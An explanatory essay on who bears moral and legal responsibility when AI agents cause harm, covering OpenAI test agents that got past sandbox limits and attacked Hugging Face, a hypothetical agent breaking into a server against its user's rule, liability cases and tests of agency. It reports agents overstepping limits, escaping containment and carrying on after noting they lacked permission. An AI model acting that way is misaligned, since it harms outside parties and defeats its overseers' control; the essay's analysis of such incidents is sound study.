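Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody could have followed thousands of them at once. A common reply to Matthias and Sparrow is to trace responsibility back to the decision to run the agents, as Aristotle traced responsibility for a thrown stone back to the decision to throw it. However, this makes people only as blameworthy for the harm as they were for the earlier decision. Someone who takes every sensible precaution before starting a useful test has done nothing wrong, even if the test later ends in disaster.

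OpenAI's responsibility for a break-in depends largely on when it happened. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried, unsuccessfully, to get around the block on internet access. If the agent had succeeded and broken into another company that day, OpenAI might have had a fairly good excuse, because it had only asked for a spreadsheet and this is the earliest such attempt in its report. By 7 July OpenAI was asking agents to hack, with safeguards off, in a test whose agents had already got out of bounds. A break-in somewhere was foreseeable by then, even if nobody could have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

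OpenAI seems to be to blame, because restarting the tests without the monitoring software looks careless. The company can answer that it had repaired the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents got out through a new one. But it should have done more than that, just as a keeper whose dog has dug under the fence should do more than fill in the hole.

It is harder to find a person to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it can be difficult even in principle to say which of them is responsible for the result. At OpenAI, the team that saw the message board in May may not have had the authority to stop later tests. The leaders who dealt with the July outage presumably had that authority, but OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent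 to them. Each of these people may therefore have a partial excuse.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps like this before machine learning did. One answer is to blame the company for leaving important knowledge scattered among its teams. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve blame beyond what its members deserve, but it can change its procedures, explain itself and pay.

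The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame, which protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a misleading light in the control room made the operators think it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

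At OpenAI, the staff on call on 27 June are the obvious people to hold responsible. They had a real choice and seem to have made a bad one, so they wouldn't simply be taking the blame for something they couldn't control. But how much blame they deserve depends on what they could see that day, how long they had, and whether anyone had told them when to stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules gave them too little guidance.

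### The blame left over

Even if everyone at OpenAI who was careless received exactly the blame they deserved, some people would still feel that this wasn't enough. If 700 humans had carried out the same attack, knowing it was outside their orders, they would be guilty of something much worse than carelessness, but no person made that choice. This is a small version of Danaher's gap. The staff can deserve blame for letting the attack happen, but nobody deserves the further blame that people would normally give to an attacker.

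A critic quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* thought OpenAI was exploiting this by saying, in effect, "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Whatever OpenAI intended, the excuse wouldn't work, because calling the agents the attackers doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for its own carelessness.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a gap in responsibility, which he treats as a flexible set of practices that can include machines. We can ask a system to explain what it did, and we can correct or restrict one that has behaved badly. OpenAI did some of this when it quarantined the main model involved and began training its models to stop when a task is impossible. But people also correct a faulty lift without holding it responsible. A human attacker could recognise that the attack was wrong and tell Hugging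 Face so, whereas retraining may make a model safer even if no person or machine has recognised a wrong. Tigard is right that people can do a lot after an AI agent causes harm, but it is much less clear that this amounts to holding the agent responsible.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps haven't said clearly when these gaps occur or why they are bad. If the fear is that developers will become careless, for example, governments can fine them or make them pay for the damage without deciding whether they deserve blame.

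Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and people accept this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on the same terms, provided it reduces overall risk and keeps the risk to each individual as low as feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have settled standards for bridges, but whether anyone can set similar standards for AI is part of the debate. OpenAI, for example, had tested the enclosure for its agents, but the agents got out by combining weaknesses nobody knew about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that people who can expect an excuse have less reason to take care, and that victims with nobody to blame may stop believing that anyone can put wrongs right.

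These are good reasons to worry about widespread gaps in responsibility, but they barely apply to the blame left over in the OpenAI case. The careless people there can still get the blame they deserve, so they still have a reason to take care. It may be unsatisfying that no human intended the attack, but Hugging Face would hardly be better off if a human had intended it.

### Taking responsibility on purpose

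According to SAN, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had contacted his company to take responsibility for the hack. Taking responsibility usually means admitting to responsibility one already has. But some philosophers think people can also take on responsibility they didn't have before. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what a military robot does.

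In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener denies that people can take on blame and punishment just by volunteering. That idea does seem odd, since an innocent person who volunteers to go to prison for somebody else's crime doesn't become guilty of it. But Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm just by saying so, before or after it happens, much as they can give consent. Someone who says "ask me about this" then owes explanations that they didn't owe before.

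Kiener's proposal would be most useful when a harm was nobody's fault, or when an agent's builders have left and somebody else has inherited it. But it relies on volunteers, who can refuse or choose their own terms. OpenAI didn't need the proposal because it already owed Hugging Face answers, but it still had a lot of control over which answers it gave. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked for the complete records of what the agents did, and for computing power worth $100 million. As of 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

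A month later, OpenAI published its own account. It had also given the METR and Redwood researchers more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates the researchers would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. So what the public knows about the OpenAI staff's decisions comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

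This is a gap in answerability, but unpredictable machines didn't create it. OpenAI could close much of it by answering more questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and analyse the training data. Injured people would then depend less on the company's goodwill, though somebody would still have to make companies agree to this arrangement.

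Compensation is simpler in principle. Hugging Face knows to bring any legal claims it has against OpenAI, which can afford to pay. If someone as hard to identify as MJ Rathbun's operator had caused the same damage, Hugging Face might have had a valid claim without knowing whom to bring it against.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to prevent responsibility gaps by designing for "meaningful human control", an idea that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

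Human approval of every step is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A lift whose doors reliably stop for a passenger may be under control with nobody watching, while a worker who clicks "approve" two hundred times an hour may have no meaningful control. Whether a machine is under control depends on the people and procedures around it as well as on the machine itself.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed the tracking condition. Some of them wrote down a good reason to stop, that they were attacking an outside company without permission, and then carried on. The tracing condition was also in doubt, because the people who had noticed the message board were not in charge of the response. OpenAI introduced new procedures partly to fix this. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the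 alert was a false alarm.

Nobody can make sense of 70,000 messages in half an hour, but the rule doesn't require responders to understand what the agents are doing before they stop them. If they are unsure, they pause the run. This avoids much of the risk that the rule satisfies the tracing condition only formally while creating another moral crumple zone. The rule would be unfair only if the company punished responders for pausing too often.

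The tracking condition is a bigger obstacle, because nobody yet knows how to build an agent that reliably meets it. Even if a developer tests an agent thoroughly, monitors it constantly and makes it easy to stop, the agent could still hurt someone in a way the tests didn't suggest. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, but the injured person would still have good reason to ask the developer for the agent's logs.

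## How do courts and lawmakers divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user?

If the developer refuses to hand over the logs, the injured person may have to sue, and she must then choose whom to sue. Several parties will have shaped the agent that harmed her. In the midnight class case, they include the model's developer, Alice, and company Y, which sold the assistant. A working document in IMDA's paper lists eight kinds of party that might be involved with an agent. Those who can change the model usually know least about the task. For example, the developer could retrain the model but has never heard of Alice's class, and Alice, who knows exactly what she wants, can influence the model only by typing to it.

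No court seems to have decided a case quite like Alice's, but courts have decided simpler ones, mostly by adapting negligence, product liability and agency law. The defendant tends to differ depending on which of these the case is brought under.

### Negligence, defective products and agency

A negligence claim can succeed against anyone in the chain who took too little care, including Alice, but negligence is hard to prove. The cloud provider, Z, would have to show what the developer or Y should have done differently, usually without seeing the training data or the test results. Even with full access, it may be unclear what counts as too little care, because nobody can say how many examples it takes to train a model properly. Some members of the IMDA group thought courts could handle this as they handle other technical evidence, while others thought AI was much harder than anything courts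 were used to.

Under product liability law, a product's maker is responsible if the injured person proves that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. American courts traditionally kept software outside these rules by treating it as information or a service, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and the death of a 14-year-old user, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead, though it hasn't decided whether the chatbot was defective.

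Agency law places responsibility on the person the agent works for. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. If a shop owner authorises a buyer to order stock, or lets suppliers believe the buyer may do so, the owner has to pay for the orders, even ones the owner would have refused. For an AI agent, the principal would be the deployer or the user.

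AI agents fit this model badly. A program can't agree to take the job, owes nobody loyalty, and can't compensate its principal for losses. A shop owner can sue a buyer who ignores instructions, but Alice can't sue her assistant. If agency law bound her to everything it did, she would have a principal's obligations without the usual way to recover her losses.

The Restatement avoids the problem by treating programs as instruments of the people who use them. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article from the American law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that this deprives companies of a defense, because they can't argue that a tool acted outside the scope of its job, as they sometimes can with an employee. Contract law doesn't need to treat programs as legal agents either. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents"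 can make a binding contract even if no human reviewed it. Under a rule like this, the Davos sponsorship that Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to could bind him.

Heyneman might reply that he never authorised the deal. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a doctrine called ratification that could defeat this reply. Under it, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it afterwards. Heyneman would be in a weaker position if he had found out about the deal and then used whatever the sponsorship paid for. If courts extend the doctrine to AI agents, a user who learns that her agent cheated to get her something would be wise to return it.

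Courts face a harder problem when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update some security credentials, so a trading firm's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake and therefore invalid. That defence required the trading firm to have known about the mistake, but only two computers were involved when the trades took place. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

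The majority's method works for a program that follows fixed rules but much less well for an AI agent, because nobody who trained the model will have thought about the particular trade. IMDA worries that a company could then escape liability simply because its agent did something the company hadn't considered. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem but makes it harder for businesses to know which deals courts will uphold.

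### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a shopping assistant

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada later refused to pay because, according to another page on the same site, the discount wasn't available after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

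Air Canada argued, without much explanation, that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers. The tribunal described this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which is what made the case famous, and rejected it. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and as Mondaq notes, it was a straightforward dispute about misleading a consumer. The chatbot answered a question on the airline's own website without choosing any steps, and the tribunal didn't need to consider whether its developer should share the cost.

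In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a company whose software employers use to screen job applicants. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the software, without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. American discrimination statutes cover both employers and their agents. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it.

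Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz see the ruling as a sign that a vendor, and not only the business that deploys its AI, can be directly liable. That seems right, but the judge was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed. The agent was Workday, a company, so the ruling doesn't make software anybody's legal agent.

The most detailed American ruling about an AI agent is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, then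 sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

Amazon argued that the assistant worked autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be held responsible for it. Perplexity replied that the assistant was only software, with no intent beyond the user's instructions. On 4 August the appeals court lifted the order. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and classed the assistant as a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, they concluded that, on these facts, the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

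The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so the judges interpreted any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary shoppers who had helped Perplexity gain access. The court said, however, that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a shopper who uses an agent those terms forbid might be breaking a contract.

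The judges say repeatedly that their ruling is narrow. They made it at an early stage of the case and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant in other contexts, such as a tort claim. A trade association for software companies still objected that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 1 December a district judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended claim but allowed the part about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity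 Clear Dismissal Bid*.

The tribunal held a deployer liable, the Workday judge thought a vendor could be, and the Ninth Circuit picked out the user. Much of the difference comes from the questions they had to answer. The Ninth Circuit had to decide who entered a computer, while the tribunal had to decide who should have checked a chatbot. The Perplexity case does not make users responsible for whatever their agents do. The shoppers in that case wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas Alice did not want hers to break into Z. The federal statute requires intentional access, so she would not have violated it even if she were considered the person who entered Z's servers.

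### When nobody meant to hack

If neither Alice nor Y nor the developer intended the break-in, perhaps nobody committed a hacking offence, even though a human who did the same thing could go to prison. Two lawsuits against OpenAI test how far existing law can go. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under the same California statute that Amazon used. OpenAI has less scope than Perplexity to blame a user for the Hugging Face attack, because it built the agents, ran them and set their task. It can still argue that it didn't know what they were doing. So far, according to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has pointed to its technical report, its slower development and a model it held back, which have little to do with what it knew in July. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop the company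 developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to take away excuses or to make it easier to sue the company behind the product.

| Law or bill | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Could make those who build or run agents liable, in civil and criminal law, when the agents hack | Announced on 1 October 2026, not law |
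| AI LEAD Act (US) | Would class AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims | Introduced, not law |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Would have helped people prove that an AI system caused their loss | Withdrawn in 2025 |

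AB 316 prevents both Alice and Y from arguing in a California court that the agent acted by itself. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and according to Mondaq, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was careless. Y could still argue that no reasonable test would have shown that the agent might do this, which in practice may protect it almost as well. The statute is most useful against defendants who have nothing to say about their testing or safeguards.

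The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the problem of intent more directly. It would give a company reason to fear prosecution for a break-in that it neither ordered nor knew about, which would be a large change. Whether that is fair depends on what a prosecutor would have to prove. Punishing a company that ignored message boards and internet escapes for weeks is much easier to defend than punishing someone whose agent had shown no sign of trouble. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe, is a different bill.) The AI LEAD Act relies on product liability instead. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, co-sponsor Dick Durbin says that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety.

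The EU's revised directive is already law and helps claimants more than either bill does. If a manufacturer won't disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when the technology is so complex that proving either would be excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. This addresses Matthias's example of the lift fairly directly, because a manufacturer can no longer disclaim responsibility for what the machine learned later.

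The withdrawn directive would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It contained a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Without the directive, those claims depend on each country's own rules of proof.

The European think tank interface proposes a scale with five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, where the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, the user remains largely liable. As autonomy rises, responsibility moves to developers and others upstream. The proposal is modeled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability away from the person in the car once the car drives itself. This makes sense when the manufacturer decides how autonomous the product is, but less sense when the user decides. MJ Rathbun's operator chose to let the agent run on its own schedule and publish without review,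 and a scale based only on autonomy would reduce the operator's liability because of that choice.

### "Solely responsible"

Legislators are trying to make developers and deployers liable, but some developers are using contracts to pass liability on to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Y's terms include a similar clause, under which Alice remains responsible for whatever the agent does.

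Contracts can be a sensible way to divide risk between companies that understand it. In one of IMDA's examples, a company lets agents buy goods and has a human check the purchases once a week. It could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, and the supplier could charge for that. Consumers rarely get to negotiate, and the IMDA group feared that each party would disclaim responsibility to the next until the end user bore all the risk. Some countries limit such disclaimers. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, for instance, a business can't exclude liability for negligently killing or injuring someone, and it can exclude liability for other negligent losses only if the exclusion is reasonable.

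A contract also generally binds only the people who made it, a rule called privity. Z never agreed to Y's terms with the developer, so Z can still sue either of them, even if those terms say "you are responsible" to Y. The terms may, however, settle who pays in the end. If Z wins against the developer, and Y had promised to cover such losses, the developer can claim the money from Y. But the developer still owes Z even if Y is bankrupt and can't pay.

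Disclaimers may help a little more than this suggests. IMDA notes that they can affect whether a company owed a duty of care, or how far that duty went. That argument could plausibly work against Alice, who read or at least accepted the warning, but it is much less convincing against Z, which had no chance to read it.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, use their distinction between legal status and attribution to fill the hole left by intent. Courts don't look inside anyone's mind to find an intention. They infer it from what people do, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds at all. So a court could also treat an agent's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular law, and attribute it to the humans or companies behind the agent. The agent is a "phantom" because it affects people's legal rights but can't itself be responsible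 for anything. Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding when to do this:

- **Autonomy and initiative.** How far did the agent's actions go beyond what a human had directed? In Alice's case they went a long way, from booking a class to breaking into a server.
- **Goal persistence.** Did the agent keep adapting to obstacles in pursuit of its objective? Alice's did.
- **Inducement of reliance.** Did the designers build it to win people's trust or affection? This matters most for companion chatbots, and it has little bearing on Z, which never relied on the agent.
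- **Opacity.** Can anyone explain or reconstruct what it did? If the company in control can't, a court might draw conclusions against it or ask the injured person for less proof.
- **Deployment context.** Was it working in a high-risk field such as healthcare, or with vulnerable people such as children? Booking an exercise class is neither.

A system might meet the standard for a tort claim but not for a criminal charge, which Gervais and Nay regard as an advantage. They also tested agents' persistence in fifty trials in which one thing after another went wrong. The agents never drifted from their objective, even when they gave up on achieving it. Some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code without being prompted to. These results support the claim that agents persist, at least under those conditions, but a court couldn't use them to determine whose intention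 the persistence expresses.

The factors seem to mix evidence of intention with reasons for stricter legal duties. People do use autonomy and persistence to judge whether an act was deliberate, but being unable to explain what a machine did is no reason to think it acted on purpose. Opacity is a good reason to make the company explain itself, though a court can shift the burden of proof without mentioning intention, as the EU's directive does. The deployment context also looks like a reason to demand more care.

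The factors help a court decide whether to treat the break-in as intentional, but they leave a larger gap, because the court must still choose among the developer, Y and Alice. Gervais and Nay say that responsibility should depend on what each party controlled, which is sensible but close to the existing test for negligence. They reply that if courts treat the agent's behaviour as legally meaningless, each human can use its autonomy as an excuse, but AB 316 removes that excuse much more simply.

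The proposal could be more useful for laws that require intention, such as the hacking statutes, but it is also riskiest there. If a court treated the agent's intention to break in as Alice's, she would be guilty of something she had tried to prevent. Gervais and Nay seem aware of this, since in criminal law they rely on recklessness and endangerment offences. These require a human to have knowingly taken a serious risk, so they don't depend on the phantom's intentions either.

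### Who pays for the break-in?

Z's negligence claim might fail before a court considers what went wrong. Z has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, and IMDA doubts that Y's relationship with Z was close enough to create one. If it were, Y might owe a duty to everyone who has a server. But companies that sell agents to the public intend customers to use them on other people's systems, so it seems odd that they should owe the owners of those systems no duty. Much of Z's loss is also purely financial, and courts in some countries, including England, are reluctant to award damages for that kind of loss in negligence.

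If Z gets past this, Alice probably pays nothing. The IMDA group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and she gave the agent a sensible rule every time. Expecting her to stay up to watch the agent would defeat the purpose of having it. The agent's chain of thought, if accurate, also helps her because it suggests that the agent understood her rule and ignored it, so a better-worded rule might have made no difference. The company that supplied the browser tool probably isn't liable either, because the tool clicked where the model directed it.

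The main defendants would be Y and the developer. Z would ask Y how it had tested the agent's tendency to ignore instructions, and why it relied on a line in a prompt instead of a proper approval step. Y has a decent answer to the second question if no such step was practical. Ordinary code can easily recognise a checkout page, but it may not recognise a break-in from a series of clicks. The developer would have to explain why its model classified the break-in as high-impact and did it anyway, and say whether it had told Y how often the model failed to ask for confirmation. If both were careless, a court would divide the damages according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

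Both would also argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm from an assistant that books restaurants. IMDA compares the case to a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company might not foresee theft, but it should foresee that the agent could lose people money, and that may be enough, as with the boy and the paraffin lamp. But if a court finds that Y and the developer took reasonable care, Z and the people whose documents leaked bear their own losses.

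A strict liability regime would avoid that result. In the version the IMDA group discussed, the law would name the parties who share liability, such as the model developer and the system provider, and Z could claim from any of them without proving fault. One of them might have to pay first and then recover the others' shares. Y is the obvious candidate because it is the easiest to find, although the developer may well have more money. Z would be paid sooner, and the dispute over fault would be left to the companies, which have the evidence.

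Some in the group objected that this would treat careful developers no better than careless ones, and that users would have less reason to take care if someone else always paid. The first objection is only partly right, because a developer whose agents cause fewer break-ins has fewer claims to pay. Another worry is that the bill could be enormous, since one break-in might expose thousands of people's documents. The group considered capping the amount or limiting how far liability extends, perhaps to those one step away from the agent. But that limit would protect Z, a business that can insure itself, and exclude the people whose identities the thieves stole.

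The EU's directive also imposes strict liability, but it would help little here. Only individuals can claim under it, so Z could not. The people whose documents leaked could not claim for lost privacy or money alone, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of personal data. Someone whose family photographs the agent had deleted from Z's servers would have a much stronger case.

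## What makes a system an agent and not just a device?

The Ninth Circuit classified Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool, while Gervais and Nay think a court could treat an agent's persistence as evidence of intention. To judge between these positions, it helps to know whether software is pursuing a goal or only reacting.

The word "agent" implies less in computing than in most philosophy. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), AI researchers often use it without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also describes the conditions for agency in AI research as much looser than those for humans. This looser sense, minimal agency, means pursuing goals by adjusting behaviour to circumstances, and it implies nothing about consciousness or morality. James's Romeo has it because he looks for another route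 when a wall blocks his way. "Pursuing goals" also needs explaining, because a falling stone reliably reaches the ground without pursuing a goal.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can find out whether something has goals by seeing whether that assumption helps us predict it. He described three ways of predicting what a thing will do:

- From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts.
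- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whatever is inside it.
- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has come across, and what it wants. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

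Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its electronics, but we can easily predict that it will take an undefended queen if we assume it has the goal of winning. For Dennett, to have goals is to be reliably predictable in this way.

The usual objection to identifying agents by Dennett's intentional stance is that thermostats would count, and Dennett more or less accepted that. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that he considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. The paper also explains that the thermostat is a borderline case because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so we gain nothing by talking about wants. A thrown stone is clearly not an agent, because saying it wants to reach the ground doesn't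 explain why it falls in a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the curve directly.

A more serious worry is that whether a system has goals seems to depend on who is watching. A being who could calculate the path of every particle would never need the intentional stance, even to predict humans. Dennett replied that such a being would miss a real pattern. It could predict every movement of a man driving home with a bottle of wine, but it wouldn't notice that he would have come by train if the car had broken down.

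### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. An observer watches what a system meets and what it does, and compares two families of explanation. A device is a fixed rule that says how to respond to each input. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best available step towards it. The calculation has four steps:

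1. Give every possible device a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and do the same for every possible goal.
2. For each device and each goal, work out how probable the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were correct.
3. Multiply each probability by its weight and add up the results within each family. Call the total for the devices D and the total for the goals G.
4. If the two families were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

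P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a robot makes eight moves across a floor with four balloons on it. Each time, it can go in four directions, only one of which is best for reaching the red balloon, and it always picks that one. The observer gives each balloon a weight of 1/4 and assumes that an agent takes the best step 90% of the time. The red balloon then contributes 1/4 × 0.9⁸ to G. The other balloons are elsewhere and add almost nothing, so G is about 0.108.

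To explain the same route by treating the robot as a device, the observer needs a table of reactions, such as "turn left if there is a wall ahead". Suppose the robot passes through five different situations, and the observer considers all four directions equally likely for each entry in the table. The chance that a random table has the right five entries is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.001), or about 99%.

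Suppose the robot goes twice around a small square instead. A table with four entries explains this, so D is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.004. Whichever balloon the robot was after, at least half its moves would be mistakes. If the three wrong directions share the remaining 10% equally, G is at most 0.9⁴ × (1/30)⁴, which is less than one in a million. D is thousands of times larger than G, so the device explanation is much better supported.

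Orseau and colleagues ran a more careful version on a simulated grid. When a yellow triangle went straight to a balloon, their figures favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device was unlikely to get there at all. When the triangle changed course from one balloon to another, it at first looked more like a device. Once the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, it looked much more like an agent. So a system can drift away from its objective, as Yao's companion chatbot did, and still count as an agent.

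The test always assigns behaviour to one of the two families, even when both explain it badly. For example, it gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random was a device. The result also depends on the observer's resources. A device could contain a program that works out the best step towards a goal, so an observer with unlimited computing power would gain only a limited amount by describing anything as an agent.

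The test also doesn't show where a goal is located. In these experiments the experimenter could make the triangle follow any route, so a puppet can pass the test. The user who types an AI agent's objective is a little like the puppeteer, so even good evidence that the agent's behaviour serves a goal isn't evidence that the goal is the agent's own.

### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a system is an agent by asking if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently and had it known this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against Orseau, McGill and Legg, since someone who looks only at what the rock does might conclude that it is an agent with the goal of stopping the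 water.

They explain the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left 30%.

The causal structure has two layers. In the first, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The second has a mechanism for each of these three variables: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the odds on where the cheese is. In a system without agents, the mechanisms usually don't respond to each other. Here the mouse's rule responds to the ice and the cheese odds, so arrows run from both to the rule. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the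 mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slip the wrong way 75% of the time. The ice and the cheese odds matter after the mouse chooses, but they still affect how it chooses, as they would if the mouse acts because of the results it expects.

The same method can separate means from ends. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. It would still respond to changes in how it gets the cheese, provided it could affect whether it got any, so in this model the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

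An investigator could use this to study the midnight class by rerunning Alice's agent in a simulation where the class no longer requires a card, and telling the agent so. If the agent stopped breaking into the server, that would be good evidence that the break-in was only a means of getting the card details. If it still broke in, she would have to look for another explanation, and Alice could argue more plausibly that the agent wasn't doing her errand.

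Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to software that recommends content. One proposal to stop such software from manipulating people is to reward it for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. But if the model was learned from past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations can change the model, and therefore what the software recommends. On this test, the software is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, which its designers were trying to prevent.

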